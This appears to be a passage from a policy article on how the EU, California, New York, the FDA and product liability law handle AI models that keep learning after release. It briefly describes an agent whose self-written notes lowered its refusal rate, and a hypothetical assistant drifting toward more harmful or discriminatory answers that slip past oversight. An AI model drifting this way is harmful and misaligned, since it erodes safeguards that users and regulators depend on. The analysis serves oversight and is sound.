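Many products built on these models also lack a baseline to compare a changed version with. A company might license a general assistant for all its staff, and its personnel department might start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. CERRE considers it unclear when this becomes a high-risk use. An agent that plans its own work could even start ranking applicants without anyone deciding that it should.

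### California and New York leave the trigger to developers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model just below the threshold could cross it through accumulated updates.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require the state to test the model or approve its release.

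SB 53 also sets no threshold for a substantial change. Instead, a large developer must publish a safety framework and explain in it how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must follow its framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

This lets companies set a sensible trigger for a learning model, such as any rise of half a percentage point in harmful answers since the last published report, or a useless one, such as a rise of half a point overnight. But the choice is public, so outsiders can at least criticise it.

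Two other duties in SB 53 don't depend on the definition of a modified model. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This duty matters for learning agents that a company keeps for its own research. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

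Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators have since amended it to follow California's approach closely, so developers will probably face the same question of when an updated model needs a new report. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

Rules about models may also fail to cover learning stored as text. If an assistant's weights stay fixed while it fills a file with bad advice to itself, its developer can argue that the model is unchanged. The EU's high-risk rules apply to the whole system, and CERRE's list of changes that may matter includes new tools, new data sources and revised standing instructions. Regulating the whole system is the better approach, given how far notes about ordinary programming lowered an agent's refusal rate in the experiment by Shao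 and colleagues.

### How medical regulators approve changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving future changes. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. If the manufacturer later makes a change that the plan covers, it doesn't need a new application. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, published in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

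- a description of the intended changes, including whether software or a person will make them and whether every device will get the same change;
- a protocol for making each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

The manufacturer of an app that flags possible melanomas in photographs of moles might want to retrain it as clinics send in new pictures. The plan might allow retraining on photographs from phones with better cameras and require each new version to find at least 90% of confirmed melanomas in a set of pictures it never trained on. The manufacturer must not release a version that finds only 88%. To have the app recommend treatment as well, the manufacturer needs to submit a new application, because the plan covers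 only changes within the device's authorised intended use. It would normally also need FDA approval to lower the 90% pass mark, since that changes the plan.

American law also protects against drift from one product to the next. A manufacturer can often bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. A rival therefore can't start from a device that has already drifted and add the same amount of change again.

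The plan works because everybody can agree on what the app is for and, eventually, on whether a mole was cancerous. The need for confirmed diagnoses also limits how often the manufacturer can update the app. If each test needs 1,000 melanomas confirmed by biopsy and the clinics supply 50 a week, the manufacturer can assemble a fresh test set only every 20 weeks, so it couldn't properly validate each new version if it retrained the app every night.

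An approved plan also does not prove that a device learns in use, since the plan may cover a single retraining by engineers each year. When the FDA first proposed such plans in 2019, the AI devices it had authorised typically had locked algorithms, which do not change with use. That description is too old to establish how many devices learn today, but it is a reason not to use the number of approved plans as a count of learning devices.

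A general assistant would be much harder to cover. It has thousands of uses, and for many of them no test can confirm whether its output was right, as a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. A developer could still use the method for narrower questions, such as how often the assistant refuses to help with biological weapons, and stop it from learning further if the result falls outside an agreed range.

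### Do rules for fixed models still fit?

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that continual learning could undermine several kinds of AI regulation. Rules that use training compute to decide which models to cover would become less reliable, because a small model might gain dangerous abilities in use. Audits before release would lose value for the reasons given earlier. If every user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users, and he thinks this could end regulation that targets individual models.

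His other main concern is responsibility. He imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company that adapts the developer's model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses the tool for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent probably could not have foreseen this, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. Learning after deployment could also weaken the alternative of regulating AI companies instead of their models, since those rules mostly govern what a company does before its product reaches users.

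One reply is that much of the law already holds companies liable for results. An insurer that illegally discriminates can be liable whether its software changed last night or ten years ago. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. Under the directive, courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. If software updates under a manufacturer's control make a product defective, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when it went on sale.

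The AI Act also relies partly on checks after release. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's guide to part of the Act, includes a recital that calls monitoring after release "key" to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents and collect information about how their products perform. The amending regulation gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

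These duties answer part of the argument because they cover a changing product without anyone having to decide when it became a new one, and because the threat of damages gives a company a reason to watch for drift. But liability usually comes after the harm, and it does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost far more than its assets. Wilf-Townsend similarly points out that users who deliberately teach a model to do something illegal may be hard to find or unable to pay.

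His argument about control also applies more to some products than others. Cursor trains and releases every checkpoint itself, so it still has the expertise and the control. The responsibility gap is much wider when a customer downloads an open model and lets it learn on a private server. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might monitor individual copies or restrict how developers let their models change. Monitoring would mean closely watching what people do with their assistants, which he recognises as a privacy problem. Restricting changes seems more practical for hosted products, and the FDA already does something similar through its plans.

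### One assistant under each set of rules

Suppose a large American company trains a general assistant with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells it in Europe and the United States. Every night the company uses the day's feedback to update the weights that all its customers share. At launch the assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of a set of dangerous requests, and each update raises that rate by 0.02 percentage points. After 25 nights the rate is 1.5%, and after a year it is 8.3%.

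| Rules | Is tonight's version a new product? | Who checks it again? | Could the slow rise escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Not if it stays within the assessed plan | Usually the provider | Yes, if the plan is vague or the provider judges each update alone |
| EU, general-purpose models | No | The provider, as a continuing duty | Less easily, though the duty concerns only systemic risks |
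| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer has substantially modified it | The developer | Yes, if its framework compares one night with the next |
| FDA change control plan | Not if the plan covers the change and the tests succeed | The manufacturer, by methods the FDA has authorised | Not if the tests measure harmful answers against a fixed limit |
| Product liability | The answer is often unimportant | Nobody has to before a claim | No, but somebody must first suffer harm |

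In California, the company's own framework determines when a new report is due. If the company promises one whenever the rate rises half a point above the last published figure, the first is due after 25 nights.

In Europe, a customer may be in the hardest position. From December 2027, a firm that turns the assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess a product that another company changes every night. The assistant's maker has to help with information and technical access, but CERRE notes that this duty does not apply if the maker has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The maker may still owe some help as a supplier, though the Act leaves this unclear. A careful customer would ask for a frozen version, or for advance notice and test results before each update.

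A clinic that wanted the assistant to examine moles would need a separate medical product. The FDA could authorise a plan for retraining that product, but the manufacturer would have to wait for enough confirmed diagnoses before each release. The medical version would therefore change a few times a year at most, rather than every night like the office version.

If the assistant gives someone dangerous advice on night 200, a court may have to decide whether it was defective that night. Test results from launch would help little, and only some of these rules would have required the company to keep the records needed to reconstruct that night's version.
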